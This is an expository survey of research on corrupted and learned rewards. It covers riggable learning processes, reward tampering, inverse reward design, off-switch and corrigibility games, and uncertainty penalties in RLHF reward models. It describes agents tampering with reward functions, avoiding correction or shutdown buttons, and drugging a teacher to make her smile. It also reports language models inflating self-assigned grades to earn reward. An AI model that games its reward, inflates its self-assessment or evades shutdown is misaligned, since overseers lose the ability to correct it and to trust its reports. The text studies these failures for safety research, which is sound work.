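| Always agree, career unknown | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but its learning process counts her answer only once she has given it. The agent therefore wastes four turns walking to get it, and these turns are the certain loss from the theory. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

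In the second case the ordinary agent chooses not to learn, because either parent would say "doctor", which would cut its reward to less than 1. If it asks neither parent, it keeps giving half weight to the banker reward, so the money is worth 5 to it.

With independent parents, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then earns −0.3 by her standard. This result depends on the designer having chosen the mother's answer as the correct one. If the designer had chosen the father's, all of the ordinary agent's 5.2 would have been true reward. The experiment shows how an agent departs from its designer's intended standard, but it cannot show that the mother gives better career advice.

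### What the answer would have been

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. The instruction could also refer to what somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

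Formally, the designer chooses a safe policy and applies the original learning process to the histories that this policy would have produced:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the safe policy but not on what the agent does, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The construction works for any learning process. In the grid, the designer chose walking east to the mother as the safe policy, so her answer became the standard and the agent could no longer choose which parent to believe.

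The paper also gives an algebraic remedy, which corrects the learned reward function after each action so that its expected value never changes. This makes the process unriggable, but it can preserve a bad starting point. If both parents are known to say "doctor" and the default policy is to ask nobody, the corrected reward function is always half banker and half doctor, and the agent still takes the money.

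### Tracing incentives with causal diagrams

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to study the same remedies. In such a diagram, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. Two rules make the diagrams useful:

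- The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.
- If every chain from that thing to a reward passes through a later decision by the agent, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but a chain of arrows shows only that one may exist.

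In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, two tiles switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. Visiting the user sets them to the intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the program wrongly rewards rocks. In the diagram, the agent's action can affect the next reward by changing the next reward function, so the agent may gain by tampering. An ordinary agent does gain in this grid, because its best plan is to set both rewards to +1 and collect all the rocks and diamonds.

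Current-RF optimization, in which an agent judges its plans by its present reward function, removes that chain but leaves open whether the agent accounts for later changes to that function. If the agent takes into account that it would pursue something else after being corrected, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid correction. It passes the user, who corrects it, and it then gathers diamonds.

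Uninfluenceable learning lets an agent plan for corrections in advance. Everitt and colleagues describe two such designs. In one, direct learning, the intended reward function is a hidden variable that affects both the rewards and the data the user provides. The agent's actions cannot change it. The data can affect rewards only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to learn more from them. On the grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible.

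This conclusion requires that the data have no direct effect on the world or the rewards, and that they carry no information about how the world works apart from what the user wants. The true-reward agent is a direct learner whose data are observed rewards. The designer of any direct learner must specify how the data relate to the intended reward. Designers often assume that users pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this assumption does not describe data that the agent has tampered with.

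A programmer could also easily make the mistake of having a direct learner form a best guess about the reward function from the data so far and score every future plan by that guess. This agent would not plan for corrections at all. To work properly, the program must predict what the agent would learn by following each plan and score the plan accordingly.

The counterfactual design needs a diagram with two halves, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The reward function from the hypothetical half scores the states in the actual half. The diagram has no path from the agent's real actions to the hypothetical reward function. If the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that it would have been rewarded for diamonds, so it gathers them. The agent can learn how the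 user makes corrections from experience if corrections work the same way in both halves, so the designer doesn't have to specify how the data relate to the intended reward.

Both designs can require a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with a reason to seek information, which it might do by forcibly interrogating the user. The agent may also disregard a genuine correction. Suppose the user reprograms a robot after seeing it break a vase. A direct learner with a poor model of the user may judge the change uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore it because the safe policy would not have broken the vase. Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the agent so that it does not resist changes to the learning process. If the learning process causes trouble, the user can then replace it with one that returns the current reward function.

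### Manipulation that remains

An agent that cannot manipulate its learning process may still manipulate people. A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a learning process that always leads to the conclusion that the agent should make its teacher smile. The agent cannot change that conclusion, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

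The counterfactual remedy has a related problem when people's preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an assistant that scores each action by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the assistant. This is close to a counterfactual reward function whose safe policy is to do nothing. In one of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would never become one unaided, and would dislike the life if he did. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is now unhappy with it. An assistant with this objective also does not try to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

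Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such cases. They found that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only behaviour it permits.

### What the designer must settle first

Armstrong and colleagues warn that letting people correct the learning process while the agent runs, an obvious safeguard, almost certainly makes the process riggable, because the agent's actions can affect what those people do. They concede that an unriggable or uninfluenceable process therefore "requires that much be sorted out rigorously in advance". In the child's case, the designer would have to decide beforehand which parent to trust, and define "parent" and "asking" precisely enough that the agent could not satisfy the definitions in some unintended way. The researchers leave open whether a process could be "almost unriggable" and still easy for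 people to change.

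## A designer's written reward read as evidence

In the shower and chess examples, a fault or tampering changed the reward on its way to the agent. A reward can also arrive exactly as written and still be wrong, because the designer wrote the wrong function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer building a robot that finds its way to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and keeping off the grass. She never thought of lava, so her function does not penalise it, and when the robot comes across lava after deployment, it drives in.

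A robot that maximises Alice's function as written behaves like the observed-reward agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a robot that treats the function as evidence about what Alice wanted, as a counterpart to the true-reward agent. They call Alice's function the "proxy reward" and the task of inferring the true reward from it "inverse reward design".

### What the proxy is evidence of

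The robot assumes only that the proxy led to good behaviour in the training environment, the setting Alice had in mind when she wrote it. It should not treat the proxy's value for lava as Alice's opinion of lava, since she had none.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a route $\xi$, such as the number of grass tiles it crosses. A reward function gives each feature a weight, so the reward for a route is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Alice's true weights are $w$ and her proxy weights are $\tilde w$. If the robot planned with $\tilde w$ in the training environment $\tilde M$, its routes would have average features $\tilde\phi$. The probability that Alice writes this proxy is then

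$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

Alice is most likely to write a proxy whose routes score well by her true weights $w$. Her skill is measured by $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero she chooses a proxy at random, and as $\beta$ rises she chooses the best one more reliably. The robot multiplies the likelihood of her proxy given $w$ by a prior over $w$ to get its posterior.

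The normalising term $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over every proxy Alice might have written. The robot cannot leave it out, because it differs from one candidate $w$ to another. A candidate that gave every route 100 extra points would have a huge numerator whatever Alice wrote, and only dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ cancels this. But there are far too many proxies to sum over. With 50 features and ten possible values for each weight, there are $10^{50}$ proxies, and the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find the routes it produces.

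Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes, which amounts to inferring Alice's reward as if she had demonstrated the proxy's route $\beta$ times.

Suppose the robot is considering two candidates for the true reward, one in which lava is harmless and one in which it is disastrous. Alice could have written a proxy that leaves lava out or one that penalises it. If the training environment contains no lava, both proxies produce the same route, so each has a likelihood of one half under either candidate. The robot's posterior about lava therefore equals its prior, whichever proxy Alice wrote. If she wrote the one that leaves lava out, a robot that took it literally would conclude that lava was harmless.

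### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid they called Lavaland, which has dirt, grass, lava and target tiles. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The baseline robot planned with the proxy as written, and the researchers measured how often each robot touched lava. They used four versions of the task:

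- In the first, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. The training maps gave no evidence about the weight on lava.
- In the second, two sensors reported the terrain and always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other.
- In the third, the robot had no feature for lava. It saw each tile as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The researchers fitted the proxy to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, which had rewards of 0.1, −0.2 and 1.
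- In the fourth, a classifier first labelled each tile as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy rewarded the label.

The robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the baseline in the first three versions. In the third, they avoided it even though nobody had told them such terrain existed, because rewards that penalised lava's unfamiliar readings fitted the training behaviour as well as the proxy did. The fourth version was much harder for all the methods because the classifier could label a lava tile as a target, and the robot then planned with that label.

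No person wrote these proxies, and in the first two versions the researchers drew them at random. The robots that inferred a posterior also planned cautiously, and the main comparison included no robot that maximised expected true reward, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from inference and how much from caution.

### Averaging over the candidates

The caution seems to have mattered a great deal. Suppose Alice's robot gets 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 per step. A short route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and a detour over dirt takes eight. The robot assigns a 90% probability to lava being harmless, with no penalty beyond the usual 1 per step, and a 10% probability to it being disastrous, with a further penalty of 10 per lava tile.

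| Route | Reward if lava is harmless | Reward if lava is disastrous | Expected true reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over lava | 6 | −14 | 4 | −14 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises expected true reward drives over the lava. It would take the detour only if it thought the disastrous candidate was more than 20% likely. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour if that probability is at all above zero.

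Since rewards are linear in the features, the expected reward of a route is also its reward under the average weights:

$$\sum_w P(w)\, w^\top \phi(\xi) = \Big(\sum_w P(w)\, w\Big)^{\!\top} \phi(\xi)$$

Here the average extra penalty for lava is 1 per tile. The robot plans exactly as it would if it were certain that lava was slightly bad to cross, although neither candidate reward function describes it that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward discards the uncertainty that took so much work to obtain.

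Maximising the average is still reasonable, and it works well if the prior is well founded, as in the six-state example. But the training environment gave no evidence about lava, so the 10% came entirely from the prior, and Alice had little basis for choosing it. Planning for the worst case hedges against the 10% being wrong.

### The price of caution

The Lavaland robots drew a sample of candidates from the posterior and judged each plan by its lowest reward under any candidate in the sample. This protects a robot only if the sample includes the disastrous candidate. With ten draws, the robot in the example would miss it about 35% of the time.

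The researchers found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more robust than taking it once for the whole route. Suppose a route crosses one tile each of two unfamiliar terrains, and one candidate reward function penalises only the first terrain, by 10, while another penalises only the second, also by 10. Taking the worst case for the whole route gives a penalty of 10, but taking it at each step gives 20. The step-by-step method is therefore more pessimistic than any single candidate, but it can work with a smaller sample because no one candidate has to be right about every danger.

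A worst-case planner also needs a zero point for its scores. Adding a constant to every route's score under one candidate reward doesn't change how that candidate ranks the routes, but it can change which candidate gives a route its lowest score. If we measure both routes relative to the short one, the short route scores 0 under either candidate, while the detour scores −4 if lava is harmless and 16 if it is disastrous. The detour now has the lower worst case, so the robot takes the short route through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points and got the best results by comparing each plan with the average features of the training routes. They suspected that this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps, and that the right choice would depend on the situation.

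Even with a good zero point, a cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including new terrain that would bring a very large reward. Liampas (2023) calls this "blindness to success" in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. Some of his cautious robots stayed near their starting point because every reward further away was too uncertain.

Liampas also tried subtracting the variance of the reward from its average. In the lava example, the short route has an average of 4 and a variance of 36, so it scores −32. A third option that was certain to lose 20 would score higher, at −20, even though the short route earns more under both candidates. Liampas acknowledges that a large enough penalty on variance could lead an agent to choose a harmful action because its result is certain.

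### Pessimism about the whole environment

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to a Bayesian agent that is uncertain about how its whole environment works. The agent ranks its models of the environment by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of its beliefs. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

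$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi'} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\kappa} V_\nu^{\pi'}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\kappa$ is the set of models the agent kept, and $V_\nu^{\pi'}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi'$ in model $\nu$, with later rewards discounted. If the agent's models were the two lava candidates, it would keep both at $\kappa = 95\%$ and take the detour. At $\kappa = 85\%$, it would keep only the harmless one and cross.

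Such an agent would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent draws one model of the environment and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform a mentor who flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, because it learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

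Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any event $E$ in a broad class, the agent's beliefs include a model $\mu_E$ that matches the real environment until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. No experience before $E$ can tell this model from the truth. Indistinguishable environments caused the failures in the No Free Lunch theorem and the six-state example, but here one of them protects the agent. As long as $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent keeps, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at most

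$$\frac{1-\kappa}{b(\mu_E)}$$

where $b(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of the model. The designer does not need to describe $E$, or even think of it. But if $b(\mu_E)$ is 0.1%, keeping the risk below 1% requires $\kappa$ to be at least 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true environment and, with it, that of $\mu_E$.

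The theorem requires the true environment to be among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable unless the class of models is very simple. Its rewards are also observed rewards. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to alter its reward sensor, if doing so is in the class of events the theorem covers. But if the mentor sometimes steps into the faulty shower, the agent has a precedent for doing the same and may learn to stay there.

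### More evidence from the designer

More evidence about the true reward can also reduce how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate proxy for each training environment instead of one that worked in all of them. The robot treats each proxy as independent evidence and multiplies the likelihoods. In studies with 30 people on a grid and 60 on a simulated robot arm, participants took 51.4% less time on average than with a single proxy, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains, while the methods performed about equally well with two or all five.

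These results come from real people, but the researchers showed participants the route the robot should take. The studies therefore tested whether people could write a reward for a known behaviour, which is easier than deciding what the behaviour should be.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) let the agent choose which questions to ask the designer. In their example, a program buys flights for Alice, who wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward function until the program picks the best flight on the list, a nonstop one for $7, and does not notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The program can discover this omission by asking her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight.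 Alice prefers the second, although she would rather buy the $7 nonstop flight than either of these.

Ordinary inverse reward design learns only which behaviour was best, so it misses the designer's preferences among the other behaviours. In simulations, asking the designer to choose from small sets of random reward functions led to better performance in new environments after as few as five questions, and selecting the sets to be informative helped further. The simulated designer answered according to the same model of human error that the agent assumed, which favours the method.

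Ratner et al. and Mindermann et al. both planned with the average of the posterior, so their agents could still drive over lava. Mindermann et al. add that their method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, however many questions it asks.

Liampas extended the method to deal with this. His agent collects batches of the environments it meets after deployment, asks about each one, and plans cautiously in the meantime. On 12 × 12 grids, the single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never identified the true reward exactly. With batches of ten environments, one question was enough, although the simulated person had to answer it separately for each of the ten. When new features kept appearing, the agent needed about 40 belief updates, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the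 start.

Early in the process, when the robot needed protection, the cautious planner earned much less reward than one that used the average. The gap closed only when the robot was nearly sure of the true reward, and by then the average was safe to use too.

### A true reward outside the candidates

More evidence helps only if one of the reward functions the agent considers is close to the true one. Bayes' rule divides all of the agent's belief among these candidates, so the resulting probabilities can't show that none of them fits. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot describes each terrain by its red, green and blue values. A reward that is a weighted sum of those values is unlikely to match the designer's preferences among dirt, grass, lava and a target.

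Suppose Alice wants a robot to find rooms at about 20°C, but the only candidates it considers for the true reward are "hotter is better" and "colder is better". She tests it in buildings where no room is above 18°C, and her proxy reward always leads it to the warmest room. If each test is ten times as likely under "hotter is better", three tests turn even odds into 1,000 to 1 in favour of that candidate. The robot then enters a building with rooms at 20°C and 45°C and goes to the hotter one. Worst-case planning gives it little protection, because it has almost ruled out "colder is better", the only candidate that ranks the 45°C room lower.

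Mindermann and colleagues produced this failure in their simulations. When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the agent considered only weighted sums of single features, its beliefs concentrated on a few candidates and its regret in new environments was high. An agent that considered the right kind of reward did well, even though its questions were still about weighted sums of single features.

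A wrong model of the designer can do the same damage. In the lava example, if the robot mistakenly thinks Alice tested her proxy on the map with the short route over lava, it will take her failure to penalise lava as a deliberate choice. With $\beta$ at 1 and the two possible proxies from before, the probability that she would write this proxy is 98% if lava is harmless and about one in nine million if it is disastrous. The robot's probability that lava is disastrous then falls from 10% to about one in 80 million, and even a cautious robot will cross.

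Overestimating Alice's skill has a similar effect, since a robot that sets $\beta$ too high treats every detail of her choice as meaningful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that designers make independent errors. If Alice overlooks the same thing every time she writes a proxy, a robot that multiplies the likelihoods will count one mistake as several pieces of evidence.

### A robot that ignores the off switch

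*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, explains why an uncertain robot might let a person step in when its beliefs are wrong. Suppose the robot in the lava example announces that it will take the short route and lets Alice switch it off, which gives a reward of 0. If she knows whether lava is harmless and acts on that knowledge, the robot's expected reward is $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 0 = 5.4$. This is more than the 4 it expects from crossing without asking or the 2 from taking the detour. So even a robot that maximises expected true reward has a reason to defer to her.

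The robot's reason to ask Alice weakens if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 21% of the time, the robot does better on average by crossing without asking. The reason disappears if the robot has no uncertainty left, because it then learns nothing from her answer.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a small programming error can also remove it. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one. The risky option is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of robots, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot thinks the risky option is worth 2 or 54.

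A faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human advises, because that option is better than the safe one under both of its candidate reward functions. A shutdown button does not help, since being shut down is worth 0. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky option loses the human 50, which lowers the human's average by 2.5. The rest of the game cannot make up for this loss, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

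Carey then considered a robot that must shut down when told to, whatever it believes. The human can now order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the button works, a faulty one will do so, since it knows that humans sometimes press the button by mistake. Carey tried two ways to remove this incentive:

- A large reward for being shut down attracts sound robots as well as faulty ones, so none of them does any useful work.
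- A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the button costs the robot something, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

The theorems about deference do not apply here because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey argued that a shutdown button exists for cases where the posterior is wrong.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors had studied such errors a few months earlier in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017). They found that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that simply obeys. They also examined how the inferring robot's performance degrades when it has the wrong features or the wrong model of human rationality. They proposed, among other things, that the robot obey at first and check whether its model predicts the orders it gets.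 If the model predicts badly, the robot keeps obeying.

Carey replied with an example of a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The human always orders the good action, so the robot's predictions look perfect, but when the robot starts to act for itself, it takes the bad action every time.

The two sides may disagree less than this exchange suggests. In a comment on the LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an adviser to the project writes that, to the best of his knowledge, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never believed they had solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. The post shows that deference can fail without any programming error. In its example, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad,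 but it does better by staying on and proposing the other. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", restores deference, because an order to shut down then means that no action is worthwhile.

Later work has mostly clarified when such an agent accepts shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) proves that the agent shuts down when it should if, among other things, the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and the agent knows everything the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but that if the human is less rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites Carey's result as a limit on the approach, because the approach can fail if the agent has a wrong prior about human values or rationality.

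Carey recommended a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module, even if the robot's reward function, prior and list of actions were all wrong. Nayebi takes a similar approach by scoring deference separately.

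## Language models trained on learned rewards

Alice could at least write a reward function for grass and dirt. A formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question is much harder to write, so developers of language models often learn the reward from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The usual version gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

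$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly. For some tasks, developers replace the reward model with an automatic grader, such as a program that runs tests on code or another language model that marks answers.

In CRMDP terms, the reward model's score is the observed reward, and what the developers want from the language model is the intended objective. The CRMDP also has a true reward, which nobody can look up in practice, so researchers use substitutes in experiments, such as the known answers to mathematics problems. A reward model that overrates padded answers will overrate the same padded answer every time, so scoring it again gives no new information, as with a second visit to the faulty shower.

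Ordinary RLHF resembles the observed-reward agent because it optimises the score without correcting for errors in it. But RLHF works by changing a language model's weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The model doesn't keep an explicit list of possible environments, weigh them by probability and pick the best of all policies. The regret theorems are about exact maximisers, so they don't predict how such a model will behave.

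### Models that grade their own answers

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied an extreme case, in which a model writes an answer, gives it a grade between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. They first prove what an ideal maximiser would do. If honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step on average, giving the top grade is better by at least

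$$1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

whatever the state and however much the agent values later rewards. Like Nayebi's proof about tampering, this is a result about the observed-reward agent.

They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each model trained under three conditions:

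- In the control condition, the reward was an external measure of accuracy and the model gave no grade.
- In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself, but the reward was still the external measure.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

Grades and accuracy differed most on summaries. When Llama graded itself, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed low, at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got about 75% of the answers right.

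The honest condition, in which models' grades had no effect on their reward, separates the effect of the reward from ordinary overconfidence. Models in this condition still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, but showed almost no inflation on the other two tasks. The 0.55 may overstate their overconfidence, because ROUGE, the accuracy measure for summaries, counts overlap with a reference text, and a good summary in different words can score far below 1.

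Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make inflation more attractive because honest work has a lower expected reward. Part of the difference between tasks also comes from the maximum grade of 1, since a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20 on average.

The models behaved as an observed-reward agent would under the lemma, but they didn't need to reason about reward. They already gave high grades some of the time, and training made those grades more common. The reward didn't depend on answer quality, so training did nothing to improve accuracy. The experiment confirms that this training setup is unsafe for small models, but it doesn't show whether they would seek control of their reward in a new situation.

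Self-reward can also entrench mistakes, since a model that is confident in a wrong answer will reward itself for repeating it. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) proposes pooling the answers of several models and using the most common one as the reference, so that the reward depends less on any one model's confidence. Methods that pool reward models in a similar way are the closest practical counterparts of the true-reward agent.

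### How an uncertain reward model scores an answer

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, usually on the same or overlapping data. Their average score is a rough estimate of the expected reward, and their disagreement a rough measure of uncertainty. A more directly Bayesian method puts a probability distribution over the weights of a single model. *RewardUQ*, a comparison of such methods, describes a version that turns each answer into a list of features $z$ and starts with a bell-shaped prior over the weights $\theta$. After training on the comparisons, the score and its uncertainty are

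$$r = \theta_{\text{best}}^\top z, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{best}}$ is the most probable set of weights, and $H$ measures how much information the data contain about each combination of features. An answer unlike those in the training comparisons has a large $u$.

A true-reward agent would use only the average, because it maximises expected true reward. Many practical systems instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which makes them cautious in the same way as the Lavaland robots. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

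$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The formula describes an imaginary opponent who can shift probability towards low rewards but incurs a penalty for each shift, and the penalty grows with $\beta$. When $\beta$ is very large, the opponent changes almost nothing and $\tilde r$ approaches the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. If the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the average minus a multiple of the variance.

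Suppose ten reward models score two answers. Eight give the first answer 1 and two give it 0, while all ten give the second answer 0.6. The first answer's scores have an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16.

| Rule | Disputed answer | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Average minus 5 × variance | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Full formula, $\beta = 1$ | 0.70 | 0.60 |
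| Full formula, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The variance rule switches to the agreed answer when the multiple exceeds 1.25. With a multiple of 10, it scores the disputed answer at −0.8, lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. With only five members, the variance estimate is also typically off by about 71%.

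Their derivation shows that Bayesian reasoning does not produce caution by itself, so the designer has to make an additional choice to get it. Under one standard way of treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference, the signs in the formula reverse and uncertainty raises the score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the disputed answer would then be worth 0.98. The true-reward agent values it at 0.8, which is between that score and the one from the original formula.

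### Measured gains

In a 2024 paper, Coste and colleagues proposed the average, lowest-score and variance rules for RLHF. They found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers. Researchers have since experimented with ways to estimate uncertainty better and with less computation.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model that outputs a mean and a spread for each answer. They used it to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the trained model's answers were better than GPT-4o's. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B won 14.6% of these comparisons. Each training method eventually made the model worse, so the table gives the highest win rate for each method and when the model reached it.

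| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| Average of five minus a variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Lowest of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty, new model | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline but barely changed the peak. The new model did best, but without its penalty it performed about as well as the single ordinary model. Too large a penalty stopped the language model from learning a stable policy. Sun and colleagues also found that disagreement among the five ordinary models hardly increased on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions or Japanese text, where it is most needed as a sign of uncertainty.

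Their own measure of uncertainty is the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other answers. If two answers have the same spread, the one whose mean lies far above all the others overlaps less and gets a smaller penalty. An exceptionally high reading was a reason for suspicion in the shower example, but it would get a lower uncertainty score under this measure. The method worked in their test, but not because it reproduces the reasoning of the true-reward agent.

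Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied best-of-N sampling, a simpler use of a reward model. The language model writes $N$ answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. With one reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% as $N$ increased and then fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$. With more answers to choose from, the highest-scoring one was more often an answer the reward model had overrated.

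Yu and colleagues trained another network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K problems. It predicts them badly for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the score. They also tried choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the reward model's score. The table gives accuracy with 512 answers per question:

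| Test | Reward score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, other reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On two of the three tests, ignoring the score gave the best results, so much of the gain must come from preferring typical answers and little from weighing the score as evidence. Preferring typical answers is closer to what the cautious robot does when it avoids unfamiliar terrain than to inferring the true reward, and it has the same drawback if the best answer is unusual.

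*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior instead of a penalty. Its reward model builds each score from many non-negative factors, and the prior favours explanations that use only a few. On a set of questions where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model.

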